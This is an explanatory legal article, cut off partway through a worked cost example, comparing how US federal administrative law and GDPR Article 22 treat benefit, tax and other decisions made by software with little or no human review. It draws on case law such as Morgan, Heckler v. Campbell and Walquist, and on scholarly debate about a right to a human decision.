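# Legal limits on fully automated administrative decisions in US federal law and under Article 22 of the EU GDPR

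## What is a fully automated administrative decision, and which laws govern it?

A fully automated administrative decision is one that a public authority makes about a particular person using software, without meaningful human review. European lawyers usually call it a solely automated decision. Public authorities use software to approve, refuse, cut and end benefits, permits, grants and legal status. This raises the legal questions of when a human must take part and what they must do for the review to count.

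US federal administrative law requires an agency to have authority for its actions, follow a fair procedure and give reasons, but it includes no general right to a human decision. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Both bodies of law predate the large language models that agencies can now use to draft decisions, rules and replies to public comments.

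### Five ways to stop a benefit

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a spinal injury has received a disability benefit for six years. When it comes up for renewal, she fills in a form and her doctor sends a report. A month later, the agency informs her by letter that payments will end because her condition has improved. The letter could read the same under any of five designs for the decision process.

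- Design A: a program compares her answers and medical codes with the eligibility rules, stops the payment and sends the letter. Nobody looks at the file.
- Design B: a program scores the file, for instance with an estimate of how likely she is to be able to work. An official reads the file with the score in view and decides.
- Design C: a program recommends stopping the payment, and an official accepts with one click.
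- Design D: a large language model drafts the decision, findings and reasons included, and an official signs it.
- Design E: software only sorts the incoming papers. It recognizes the doctor's report, attaches it to her file and puts the file in an official's queue. The official does the rest.

Design A is a solely automated decision under any definition. Design E ordinarily is not, although sorting can also do harm. If the software attaches the doctor's report to the wrong file, the official decides without it. Whether designs B, C and D are solely automated depends on what the official does. Meaningful human review requires someone who considers the case itself and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result. Rubber-stamping is approving a machine's output without examining it. Under design C, the computer logs the same click whether the official reviews the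 case meaningfully or rubber-stamps the output.

A score can determine the outcome of a case just as a recommendation can. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations that followed a workshop on government AI, give the example of a loan officer whose rules allow loans only to people with credit scores above 580. When the officer refuses an applicant who scores 580, the officer has contributed nothing to the decision, and Landau and colleagues treat the refusal as the algorithm's. Design B likewise becomes design A once the agency tells its staff to stop every payment below a certain score.

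Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, reached a similar test when analyzing the predecessor of Article 22. On a very strict reading, the word "solely" would cover no decisions, because people write every program. Bygrave therefore took it to include a decision formally made by a person if no person actively assessed it before it became final. An authority also cannot avoid the rule by labeling the output "advice" if it is likely to act on that output.

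Even an official who means to examine the file may follow the program when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It makes review hard to tell apart from rubber-stamping, both for outsiders and sometimes for the official.

The language model in design D is a drafting tool, which writes text for an official to adopt, edit or reject. The order of events matters. The model supplies only the wording if the official reads the file, concludes that the woman can work and then asks for a letter saying so. But if the official opens a finished draft before deciding, the model has also supplied the conclusion and a page of fluent reasons to agree with it.

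### The American framework

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, so any dispute about its software begins with what that statute allows. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) adds default procedures for all federal agencies and standards for courts reviewing their actions.

The APA separates adjudication, in which an agency decides a particular case such as a benefit claim, from rulemaking, in which it makes general rules, usually after publishing a proposal and considering public comments. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), a primer for Congress, illustrates the difference with two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver. In 1908 the Court held that the city had to offer the residents of one district an oral hearing before making them pay a tax. In 1915 it held that state boards could raise the taxable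 value of all property in Denver without hearing the owners. The 1908 tax fell on relatively few people, on individual grounds, while the 1915 order affected every property owner in the city.

When benefit software stops one woman's payment, that is adjudication. But a threshold that programmers write into design A applies to every claimant, so it works much like a rule, whether or not the agency published it as one.

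Adjudication is "formal" if a statute requires a trial-type hearing under the APA. An administrative law judge, an official with unusual independence from the agency, presides over the hearing. The parties may cross-examine witnesses, and the decision must contain findings and conclusions. All other adjudication is "informal", even the adversarial hearings in immigration courts, which fall outside the APA's formal provisions. The vast majority of federal adjudication is informal. In *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, a study for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Asimow (2023) examined the informal decisions for which no law requires an evidentiary hearing, and found that their number is enormous and impossible to count. They range from a forest ranger's choice of who gets the last campsite to the approval of new drugs and the denial of citizenship.

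Social Security disability cases make up most of the formal hearings, but agency staff decide each case first. Asimow calls this the "frontline decision", and the case goes to a hearing before a judge only if the claimant contests it. All five designs produce a frontline decision, so under design A the woman might meet a human decision-maker only if she appeals.

The Constitution sets a minimum through procedural due process, which requires fair procedure, such as notice and a chance to be heard, before or after government takes away liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment applies this requirement to federal agencies, and the Fourteenth applies it to the states, which administer many federally funded benefits and which the APA does not cover. Federal agencies must also follow their own procedural regulations. As Harrington and Sheffner explain, courts may not add procedures to agency adjudication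 beyond what these sources require. A judge therefore needs a legal text that forbids letting a computer program stop a benefit, and cannot block the practice merely because it seems unwise.

Under the APA, people can presumptively challenge a final agency decision in court, whether the adjudication was formal or informal. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court sets aside agency action that lacks adequate reasoning. It bases its review on the administrative record, which consists of the documents and materials that agency decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The APA also generally requires an agency to notify a person of its grounds for denying a request. Designs A and C are hard to fit into this scheme because it is unclear what the decision-maker "considered" when nobody opened the file, or when an official saw one line on a screen.

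### The European framework

The GDPR is a regulation, and EU regulations are binding in their entirety and directly applicable in the member states, according to EUR-Lex's official summary *European Union regulations*. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* explains that a directive instead binds each country to a result and leaves the country to write national law that achieves it. Because the GDPR applies directly, the woman in the invented case could rely on Article 22 itself if she lived in Leipzig. She would bring her claim against the controller, the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, which here is the benefit agency.

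She could complain to a data protection authority, the independent national regulator that enforces the GDPR. The authority can investigate and order the agency to change its practice without her having to sue. The United States has no general counterpart to this regulator. She could also go to a national court. If the case depends on what the GDPR means, that court can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations are binding. The European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure* explains that these references are meant to help national judges and keep EU law uniform. Because a reference is not an appeal, the CJEU can rule on the meaning of "solely", but the German court must decide whether the official who clicked "accept" did enough.

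National administrative law also applies, with its own appeals and duties to give reasons. Bygrave expected Article 22's predecessor to matter more for companies than for public bodies because people in many countries could already appeal against a government decision but not a bank's.

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The European rule began in France. In the 1970s, the state set up files that it could link through a single national identification number. According to a later report of the Assemblée nationale, parliament reacted by passing the data protection law of 6 January 1978, after a commission had studied the matter in the Tricot report.

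Article 2 of the final text, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), distinguished court decisions from administrative and private ones, a distinction that later European law dropped. A court decision that involved assessing human behavior could not be based on an automated profile of the person at all, while an administrative or private decision of that kind could not be based only on such a profile. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them. This right was not limited to decisions based only on automated processing, so it would have helped the claimant under both design A and design B. The law also created an independent regulator, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Its members took office on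 5 December 1978, and the law came fully into force on 1 January 1980, according to the CNIL's *1er rapport annuel 1978 1980*.

Few countries copied the French rule until the European Commission took it up. In 1990, the Commission's first draft of a data protection directive closely followed the French wording. It gave people the right to refuse any decision by an authority or a private body that judged their conduct solely on an automated profile. Bygrave identifies two main worries behind the proposal. The first was that people would lose any influence over important decisions if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. The second was that, because a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", officials would give it too much weight and abdicate their responsibility. This second worry applies to designs B and C as much as to design A, but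 the rule that emerged covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

That rule was Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995. It covered decisions that had legal effects on a person or significantly affected them, and that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Exceptions allowed such decisions in connection with contracts or under a law with safeguards. Member states did not have to ban the decisions it covered. They could comply by giving people a right to object and allowing the practice to continue wherever nobody did. Italy prohibited such decisions by courts and public authorities but gave people only a right to object to those of private companies. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection achieved little, because the controller had to review its criteria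 critically but could then keep them.

The EU replaced the directive with the GDPR in 2016. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, still covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. It no longer requires that the processing evaluate personal aspects, and it mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behavior, only as something the rule includes. A program that ends a benefit payment because a form arrived two weeks late doesn't evaluate personal aspects. It would have been hard to fit under the 1978 and 1995 texts, but it falls within the wording of Article 22. A separate directive from the same year sets a similar rule for police and prosecutors.

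The wording of Article 22 may change again. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but Parliament had not yet adopted its own, which it must do before talks can begin. An earlier compromise text, from April, preserved Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions (Council of the EU, 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*). Its main clarification concerned decisions necessary for a contract, so it affects banks and insurers more than benefit agencies.

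### Two different objections to the same letter

American institutions responded differently to computers in the same years. Landau and colleagues recount that a 1973 federal study on computers and citizens' rights led to the Privacy Act, which gave people access to their own records. The Supreme Court held in cases including *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) and *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that people whose rights are affected by a government decision must have notice and a hearing at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner. These protections apply whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. US law mostly tests the agency's authority, procedure and reasons, while Article 22 protects individuals against certain fully automated decisions.

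Suppose the program in design A correctly stops the woman's benefit because she has recovered, the letter explains the reason, and she can appeal before payments end. An American court would find little to object to, provided no statute or regulation reserves the decision to an official. A European agency would still have to fit the decision within one of Article 22's exceptions, most likely a national law that authorizes it and lays down safeguards. If an official instead studied the whole file unaided and stopped the benefit for a bad reason, Article 22 would not help the woman, because a person made the decision. She would have to challenge the reasoning under national administrative law, much as an American claimant would challenge it in federal court.

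## Does US federal law require a human to decide?

No general federal statute requires a person to decide an individual's case. White House policies instruct agencies on how to supervise their AI systems, but Congress has enacted nothing equivalent to Article 22. Someone who objects that a machine decided her case must therefore rely on a more specific source, such as the statute governing the benefit, the constitutional rules on appointing officers, or the hearing provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. These sources reserve some decisions for people, but seldom the frontline decision to stop a benefit.

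### Statutes that name the decision-maker

Congress sometimes defines the decision-maker in a way that only a person can satisfy. An immigration judge must conduct ordinary proceedings to decide whether the government can deport someone, and the statute defines an immigration judge as an attorney whom the Attorney General appoints. In disability cases, the Social Security Administration (SSA) must make "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review before it issues an initial determination. That requirement would be a serious obstacle to design A, in which a program stops the woman's payment without anyone opening her file, but it would not rule out a program that applied the eligibility rules to a doctor's findings.

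Courts can enforce such provisions strictly. The federal wiretapping statute allowed only the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, to authorize an application for a wiretap. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved the application. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use the resulting evidence.

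Most statutes are looser and give the decision to "the Secretary" or "the Commissioner", who could not decide every case, so staff act in that official's name. The leading case on how far an agency may delegate its decisions is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether a lack of access would "impair" a competitor's service. After courts twice rejected its attempts, it left much of that question to state utility commissions, which knew their own markets.

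Nothing in the Act forbade this arrangement, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, struck it down. Officials may delegate a decision to their subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but they may delegate it to outsiders, public or private, only if Congress has affirmatively allowed it. For example, Stephenson (2021) explains in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* that when a statute says "the Attorney General" must determine something, the Attorney General may normally leave the matter to a deputy in the Justice Department but not to someone outside it.

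An agency may still make another body's consent a reasonable condition of a permit, rely on outsiders to gather facts, or ask them for advice. But it may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision and call it advice. The FCC had offered to hear complaints about the state commissions' decisions, but gave no assurance of when or whether it would respond. The D.C. Circuit held that vague promises of final review could not make an unlawful delegation lawful.

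Software fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is neither a subordinate nor an outside party, so the court's reasons are more helpful than its categories. The court worried that delegating to outsiders would blur accountability, and that outsiders might pursue goals different from those of the agency and the statute. Neither concern is strong if the agency's own staff wrote the program and can explain it, and the program then looks like a tool. Both apply when a contractor chose the cutoff and nobody at the agency can say why. On this reasoning, who set the criteria matters much more than whether an official glances at the file. An agency that wrote its own published rules into design A might therefore have a stronger legal position than one whose officials, under design B, defer to a contractor's secret score.

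The Supreme Court has since been lenient about how closely an agency must check an outsider's figures. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a private company calculated the projections behind a charge on telephone carriers. The challengers objected that the FCC routinely adopted those projections. The Court upheld the scheme because the company advised the FCC, which had the power to decide.

A claimant can also argue that the Commissioner of Social Security cannot delegate decisions to a program, because the statute allows delegation to the agency's "officers and employees" and a program is neither. The agency would reply that it has delegated nothing, and that the Commissioner decides using the program, much as earlier officials used printed tables. Until 2024, a court might have deferred to the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference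 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now have to decide independently what the statute allows.

### Officers and the Appointments Clause

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution governs who may hold significant federal power. The President appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

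In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the administrative law judges who heard fraud cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers, because they held continuing posts and exercised significant discretion when they took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that could become final. The agency's staff had selected these judges, so Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of them had found liable, was entitled to a new hearing before a different, properly appointed official.

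Administrative patent judges could once cancel a patent without any superior in the executive branch being able to review the decision. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed them, which is sufficient for inferior officers, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that inferior officers could not make decisions that no superior could review. The Court therefore allowed the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, to review the judges' decisions.

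Neither case concerned software, so applying them to it takes some guesswork. If a program took over the whole job of the judge in *Lucia*, a claimant could object that nobody with a valid appointment was exercising the judge's power. The government would answer that the officer who adopted the program was exercising it. *Arthrex* suggests that, for decisions of this weight, a properly appointed superior must at least be able to reverse the result. But the Director only needs the authority to review patent decisions and does not have to review each one. The Appointments Clause is therefore compatible with a system in which a human could step in but almost never does. The clause is even less relevant to frontline benefit decisions, because the examiners who make them are generally employees rather than officers.

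### "The one who decides must hear"

The closest American counterpart to meaningful human review comes from a long dispute over the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, issued an order capping the fees that agents there could charge for selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing", but the agents alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and had signed the order after talking to his staff.

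In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture would be invalid if, as alleged, he had made it without considering the evidence. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." This meant that the officer who made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified it, but did not have to sit through the testimony. An examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyze it.

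Software that sorts the papers, as in design E, does some of the work that Hughes allowed subordinates to do. Summarizing the evidence might also be allowed, although an official who reads only the summary would miss anything the software left out. Design D, in which a language model drafts the whole decision, would break the rule if the official signed the draft without considering the evidence. However, the rule applies to decisions for which the law requires a hearing, and most frontline decisions are made without one.

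The duty to consider the evidence is also hard to enforce, because a claimant ordinarily can't question the official about whether she did. The lower court let the agents question Wallace, who testified that he had dipped into a record of more than 10,000 pages to get its drift and had read the agents' brief. The Supreme Court set his order aside in 1938 on a different ground, that the agents had never learned what the government was claiming against them. Wallace then issued a new order, and the agents questioned him again. When the case reached the Supreme Court for the fourth time, in 1941, Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have been questioned, because courts do not probe how a judge reached a decision and they owe administrators the same respect.

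*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) allows courts to inquire into an official's thinking in some cases. Transportation Secretary John Volpe had approved federal money for a highway through a Memphis park without giving written findings. The government tried to defend the decision with affidavits prepared for the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for review on the full administrative record. It added that when an official has made formal findings, a court may inquire into her thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. Without such findings, questioning the official may be the only way to learn why she acted.

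The exception gives agencies a reason to write explanations at the time of the decision, which is generally good. But a drafting tool can produce a full set of findings with almost no effort. In design D, the draft protects the official from questions about whether she read it, even if she didn't.

Circumstantial evidence has not helped claimants much. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a Lebanese man seeking asylum showed that the official who rejected his appeal had decided more than 50 cases on the same day, or about one every ten minutes. The federal appeals court in Boston did not accept this as proof that the official had failed to review the case. A computer log showing that an official accepted a recommendation without ever opening the file could be better evidence, because it would concern what she did rather than what she thought. A court might treat it as the strong showing that *Overton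 Park* requires.

### Formal hearings and all the rest

The APA requires a person to preside over formal hearings. Under section 556, the agency, one or more of its members, or an administrative law judge must preside when the parties present evidence. Section 554 generally requires the employee who presided to make the initial or recommended decision, and forbids that employee to work under the agency's investigators or prosecutors. A party can ask the presiding employee to withdraw for personal bias. An administrative law judge may still use software to navigate the exhibits.

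These provisions apply only to formal adjudication, and even there Congress made exceptions. One covers decisions that rest solely on "inspections, tests, or elections", such as grading grain or examining pilots. Congress thought in 1946 that a hearing added little when an examiner could inspect or measure the thing in dispute. An agency might argue that a disability score is a test in this sense. That argument would be weak if the score depended on contestable judgments about a person's health, because hearings are meant to resolve such judgments.

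The APA requires very little for informal decisions. Under section 555(e), an agency that denies a written application must give prompt notice. It must also briefly state the grounds, unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. A program can send both the notice and the statement. Section 555(b) lets an interested person appear before the agency or "its responsible employees" to have an issue settled, but only "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". Congress evidently expected claimants to be able to talk to an employee, but it did not require that employee to make the decision, and courts may not add that requirement.

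### How much a fixed rule can settle

Even where a claimant has a right to a hearing before a person, an agency can settle part of the decision in advance. In 1978 the SSA adopted a table, known as the grid, for deciding whether people with physical impairments could find other work. The table listed a result, disabled or not disabled, for each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience. Before then, vocational experts testified at individual hearings about what jobs existed, and they sometimes reached different conclusions about similar people.

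Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, lost her claim for Social Security disability benefits under the grid. The administrative law judge decided that she could still do light work, then found her not disabled by applying the grid to her age, education and experience. An appeals court held that the agency had to identify particular jobs that she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). It held that the agency could decide by rule whether the national economy has jobs for people with certain abilities, because that is a general question that need not be relitigated at every hearing. The agency still had to determine Campbell's own abilities from the evidence in her case, and she could argue that the grid did not fit her.

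Because a program can read a table, *Campbell* supports automating the last step of such a decision, once someone has established the facts about the claimant. It does not support using a program that relies on presumed facts instead. The Court insisted on this distinction in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), when it struck down rules that denied benefits to disabled children whose impairments did not match or equal one on an official list. The statute required the agency to assess how severely each child was affected, and the list did not allow for that.

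The SSA had also published the grid as a proposed rule and taken comments on it, but a cutoff that exists only in a program's code has not been through that process. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) mentions a Colorado benefits system that applied over 900 rules on which the state had never sought public comment. One led caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were beggars, which no law required. *Campbell* let an agency replace repeated argument with a published rule, whereas an unpublished rule gives the claimant nothing to argue against.

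### The Computer Matching Act

Congress has twice written rules for decisions that begin with a computer. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 amended the Privacy Act. It applies when an agency compares two sets of records electronically, for instance to find people who receive a federal benefit and also have undeclared wages. Under 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), the agency may not cut, suspend or end a benefit because of what the comparison turned up until it has taken three steps:

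- It must independently verify the information. This means investigating the specific facts about the person, including, where relevant, how much money was involved, whether the person could actually use it, and when.
- It must send the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them.
- It must wait until the time for a reply has run out, which is 30 days if the program has no period of its own.

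The agency may skip verification if its internal Data Integrity Board finds a high degree of confidence in the data, and the data are limited to a person's identity and the amount of federal benefits paid. It may also act early to protect public health or safety.

The verification rule guards against a common matching error, such as treating the money in a claimant's bank account as hers when it belongs to her mother. Checking a second database would not help if it repeated the first one's mistake, so in practice someone will often have to make inquiries. But the Act does not expressly require a person to make them or to take the final decision. It also covers only matches between separate sets of records, so it probably would not cover Design A, which compares the woman's own form with the eligibility rules, or a score that a model computed from her medical file.

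The definition of a matching program excludes comparisons for tax administration, and there Congress took a different approach.

### Who supervises the computer?

Section 6751(b) of the tax code bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who determined it has "personally approved" it in writing. The section exempts certain listed penalties, mostly for late filing and late payment, and "any other penalty automatically calculated through electronic means". Congress adopted the approval rule in 1998 because it feared that IRS agents were threatening people with unjustified penalties to make them settle.

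The exemption is important in practice. The IRS imposed 38.2 million income-tax penalties on individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal year 2023. More than 98 percent were of kinds it generally imposes electronically, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024), a legislative proposal from the IRS's internal ombudsman. Most of the penalties were for paying late or for paying too little during the year.

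In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the U.S. Tax Court considered whether the exemption applied to a penalty outside the statutory list. Craig and Maria Walquist, of Minnesota, reported $94,114 of income for 2014 and deducted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", a deduction that does not exist. They also left out $1,215 of unemployment compensation. An IRS computer detected the missing payment by comparing their return with information from the state, and a program then handled the case.

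On 26 July 2017 the program sent the Walquists a letter proposing $13,832 in additional tax and a penalty of $2,766, which was 20 percent of that tax. The penalty applied because the understatement exceeded both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. A reply would have gone to a human examiner. The couple did not reply, and no IRS examiner had reviewed the penalty when the program issued a notice of deficiency on 30 August, which allows a taxpayer to go to court.

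The court held that no supervisor needed to approve the penalty. A formula determined both whether the penalty applied and how large it was, as with the late-filing penalties that Congress had exempted by name. The approval rule was meant to stop penalties from being used as bargaining chips, and a computer that imposes a penalty automatically isn't using it that way. Treating the program as "the individual making such determination" also made no sense to the judge, Albert Lauber, because the IRS would then have to identify the program's immediate supervisor.

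However, the program's figures were wrong. It had calculated the tax on all the income that others had reported for the Walquists, ignoring the $6,466 that the couple had effectively declared after their invented deduction. After the couple went to court, the IRS reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. The court fined the Walquists $12,500 for frivolous arguments, but the program would presumably have made the same mistake with an honest taxpayer who had missed the letter.

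Later that year, the U.S. Tax Court exempted a computer-generated penalty for a company's late return. In another opinion, published by Tax Notes as *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, the court exempted a penalty under section 6721(e) for intentional disregard of a duty to file, because the taxpayer had not answered the IRS's letter and a program had set the penalty without human intervention. Intent cannot be determined by arithmetic, so this opinion goes beyond the reasoning in *Walquist*.

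The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), a Treasury regulation, adopts a similarly broad test. A penalty counts as automatically calculated if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it, unless the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the penalty becomes final. Asking for more time is not a challenge. In one of the regulation's examples, a taxpayer gets an extension, sends nothing further, and receives an automatic notice of deficiency that needs no supervisor's approval. The American Bar Association's tax section had asked for a definition that used the factors from *Walquist*, according to Tax Notes' *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs*, but the Treasury kept its own definition.

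If a taxpayer objects to a penalty but no IRS employee considers the objection, the penalty remains "automatic" and needs no supervisor's approval. When a commenter pointed this out, the IRS replied that its policy is to give evidence full and fair consideration, and that in any case no individual would have made a determination for a supervisor to approve.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service accepts automation for mechanical penalties but objects to it for negligence, which depends on whether someone made a reasonable attempt to comply. An IRS program proposes a negligence penalty when income appears to be missing from a return for the second year in a row. The program can't detect whether the payer's form contained an error or went to an old address. Some people also fail to reply because they have moved, or because they accept the extra tax and don't realize that they must answer separately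 to avoid the penalty. The Service therefore wants Congress to require an employee to determine every negligence penalty and a supervisor to approve it. The Treasury has instead asked Congress to exempt all penalties in the same category.

The proposed *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* addresses a different problem, the timing of approval. It would require a supervisor to approve a penalty before the IRS sends any written communication about it. The House passed the bill on 1 December 2025, as Leddy reported in *House Passes Two Taxpayer Protection Bills*, and it was pending in the Senate in early 2026, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service.

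Section 6751(b) does nearly the opposite of Article 22. Article 22 restricts decisions made without a person, while section 6751(b) requires a second person to check a penalty decided by the first and exempts automatic penalties. The exemption is also good evidence that federal law has no implicit general requirement that a human decide. If every penalty already needed a human determination, Congress would have had no automatic penalties to exempt.

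### Whether the law should require more

Legal scholars disagree about whether current law is adequate. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could automate many decisions, including adjudication, under existing doctrine. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. In Coglianese and Lehr's view, a machine-learning system will always have such a principle because it needs a precisely stated goal, called an objective function. An algorithm also has no interests of its own, unlike the private parties whom courts distrust as delegates.

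Coglianese has since argued that automated decisions can also meet the requirement that agencies give reasons. An inspector who penalizes a food company for storing meat at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer was accurate, but need not explain how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe what its algorithm was designed to do and show that it had tested the results. He argues that this should satisfy arbitrary-and-capricious review, and that the due process test of *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs errors and costs, would favor a program that reduced both. In some places, human judges' decisions are inconsistent enough that they would be easy to improve on. He cites one Social Security office where individual judges granted anywhere from less than 10 percent to over 90 percent of claims.

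The thermometer comparison works best where everyone agrees on what is being measured, as with temperature, which has an agreed scale. But whether a woman with a spinal injury can work depends partly on how much pain the law requires her to tolerate, and testing the program against past decisions would mean accepting whatever the judges assumed about that.

Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function resembles an intelligible principle, because a number to maximize is not guidance to a responsible official. Their larger complaint is that Coglianese and Lehr apply the test for delegation but overlook the reasons for it. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts have let Congress delegate so much of it to agencies because agencies have expertise, can exercise discretion and can respond flexibly to circumstances. In their view, an agency that hands its decisions to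 a system it does not understand gives up those qualities and so loses the justification for its power.

Calo and Citron's main example comes from Arkansas, where an algorithm replaced the nurses who had assessed how much home care disabled people needed. It reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. The case is strong evidence about Arkansas, but most of their examples involve state agencies, and they acknowledge that applying the lesson to federal agencies rests on an assumption. Their objection also does not apply to every system, because an agency that builds, understands and corrects its own system may be using its expertise. They want agencies to adopt technology where it strengthens their ability to plan and respond.

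Both sides therefore leave room for decisions without a human, and Aziz Huq defends that conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: that people decide more accurately, that individuals have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machines treat people as members of groups, and that machine decisions harm others besides the person concerned. He found that none justified such a right. Officials also make mistakes, rely on stereotypes and give reasons that do not match their real ones. Huq instead proposed an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system over its accuracy, its use of private information or its discriminatory effects.

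The error in *Walquist* partly supports his approach. The program used the wrong method, so an audit could have protected everyone it affected, while individual review helped only people who answered the letter or went to court. His approach is harder to apply to negligence penalties, because even a better-calibrated program could not detect that a form had gone to an old address if it never received a record of the address. The taxpayer would have to explain what happened, and the IRS would need a person, or at least a process, able to understand the explanation and act on it. Coglianese also opposes a right to a human decision, but he would have courts develop a right to human empathy, which in serious cases would let people subject to an automated process speak to someone who would listen and help.

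## What does due process require when software cuts a benefit?

Plaintiffs in several leading cases about government software have relied on procedural due process. They challenged software used by state agencies and a school district, so their claims rested on the Fourteenth Amendment.

### Hearings before and after the cut

In the 1960s, New York welfare officials stopped a woman's payments because her landlady wrongly told them that her husband visited every night. State law gave her a hearing only afterward, and she waited four months for it. *Michigan Law Review*'s *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* recounts that she and her four small children lost their apartment because she could not pay the rent, and that the children lost weight and fell ill. She joined a class action that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

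The Court held that a state must give a welfare recipient an evidentiary hearing before it stops her payments. The state must first send her timely notice of its reasons. The hearing need not resemble a trial, but she must be able to confront the witnesses against her and present evidence and arguments orally to an impartial decision-maker. She may bring a lawyer, although the state need not provide one.

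Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed a less demanding procedure for Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his health sent him a questionnaire and consulted his doctors. It then told him that it proposed to end his payments, and let him respond in writing. He had no oral hearing before the payments stopped, and the Court held that he was not entitled to one. It weighed three factors:

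- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of more or different procedure;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra procedure.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, are not based on financial need, so the Court expected a wrongful cut to cause less hardship. It also considered doctors' reports more reliable than the testimony that often decided welfare cases, such as a landlady's tip. Finally, hearings before every cut would have been expensive.

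The woman with the spinal injury is in much the same position as Eldridge, but design A gives her less protection than he had. Eldridge could answer the agency's evidence in writing before his payments stopped, while she gets a letter after hers have stopped. Design A also reduces her doctor's report to medical codes, and the Court's confidence in doctors does not extend to the process that produced those codes.

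### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures can show how the Court's three factors interact, although the Court did not turn them into a formula.

Suppose design A selects 10,000 benefits to stop each year. Having a person check each file before the payment stops would cost $120 a file, or $1.2 million a year, and would catch half of the program's errors. A claimant who wrongly loses her benefit and never appeals loses $20,000. If she appeals, she wins and receives the missed payments, but each month of waiting costs her $1,000 in debt, late fees and missed treatment.

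The average wrongful cut does $16,000 of harm if appeals take a year and half of the wrongly cut claimants file one, but $1,950 if appeals take a month and 95 percent file. The harm that human review prevents is the number of errors it catches multiplied by the average harm per error.

| Program's error rate | Harm prevented if appeals are slow | Harm prevented if appeals are prompt |
|---|---|---|
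| 1% | $800,000 | $97,500 |
| 10% | $8 million | $975,000 |
| 20% | $16 million | $1.95 million |

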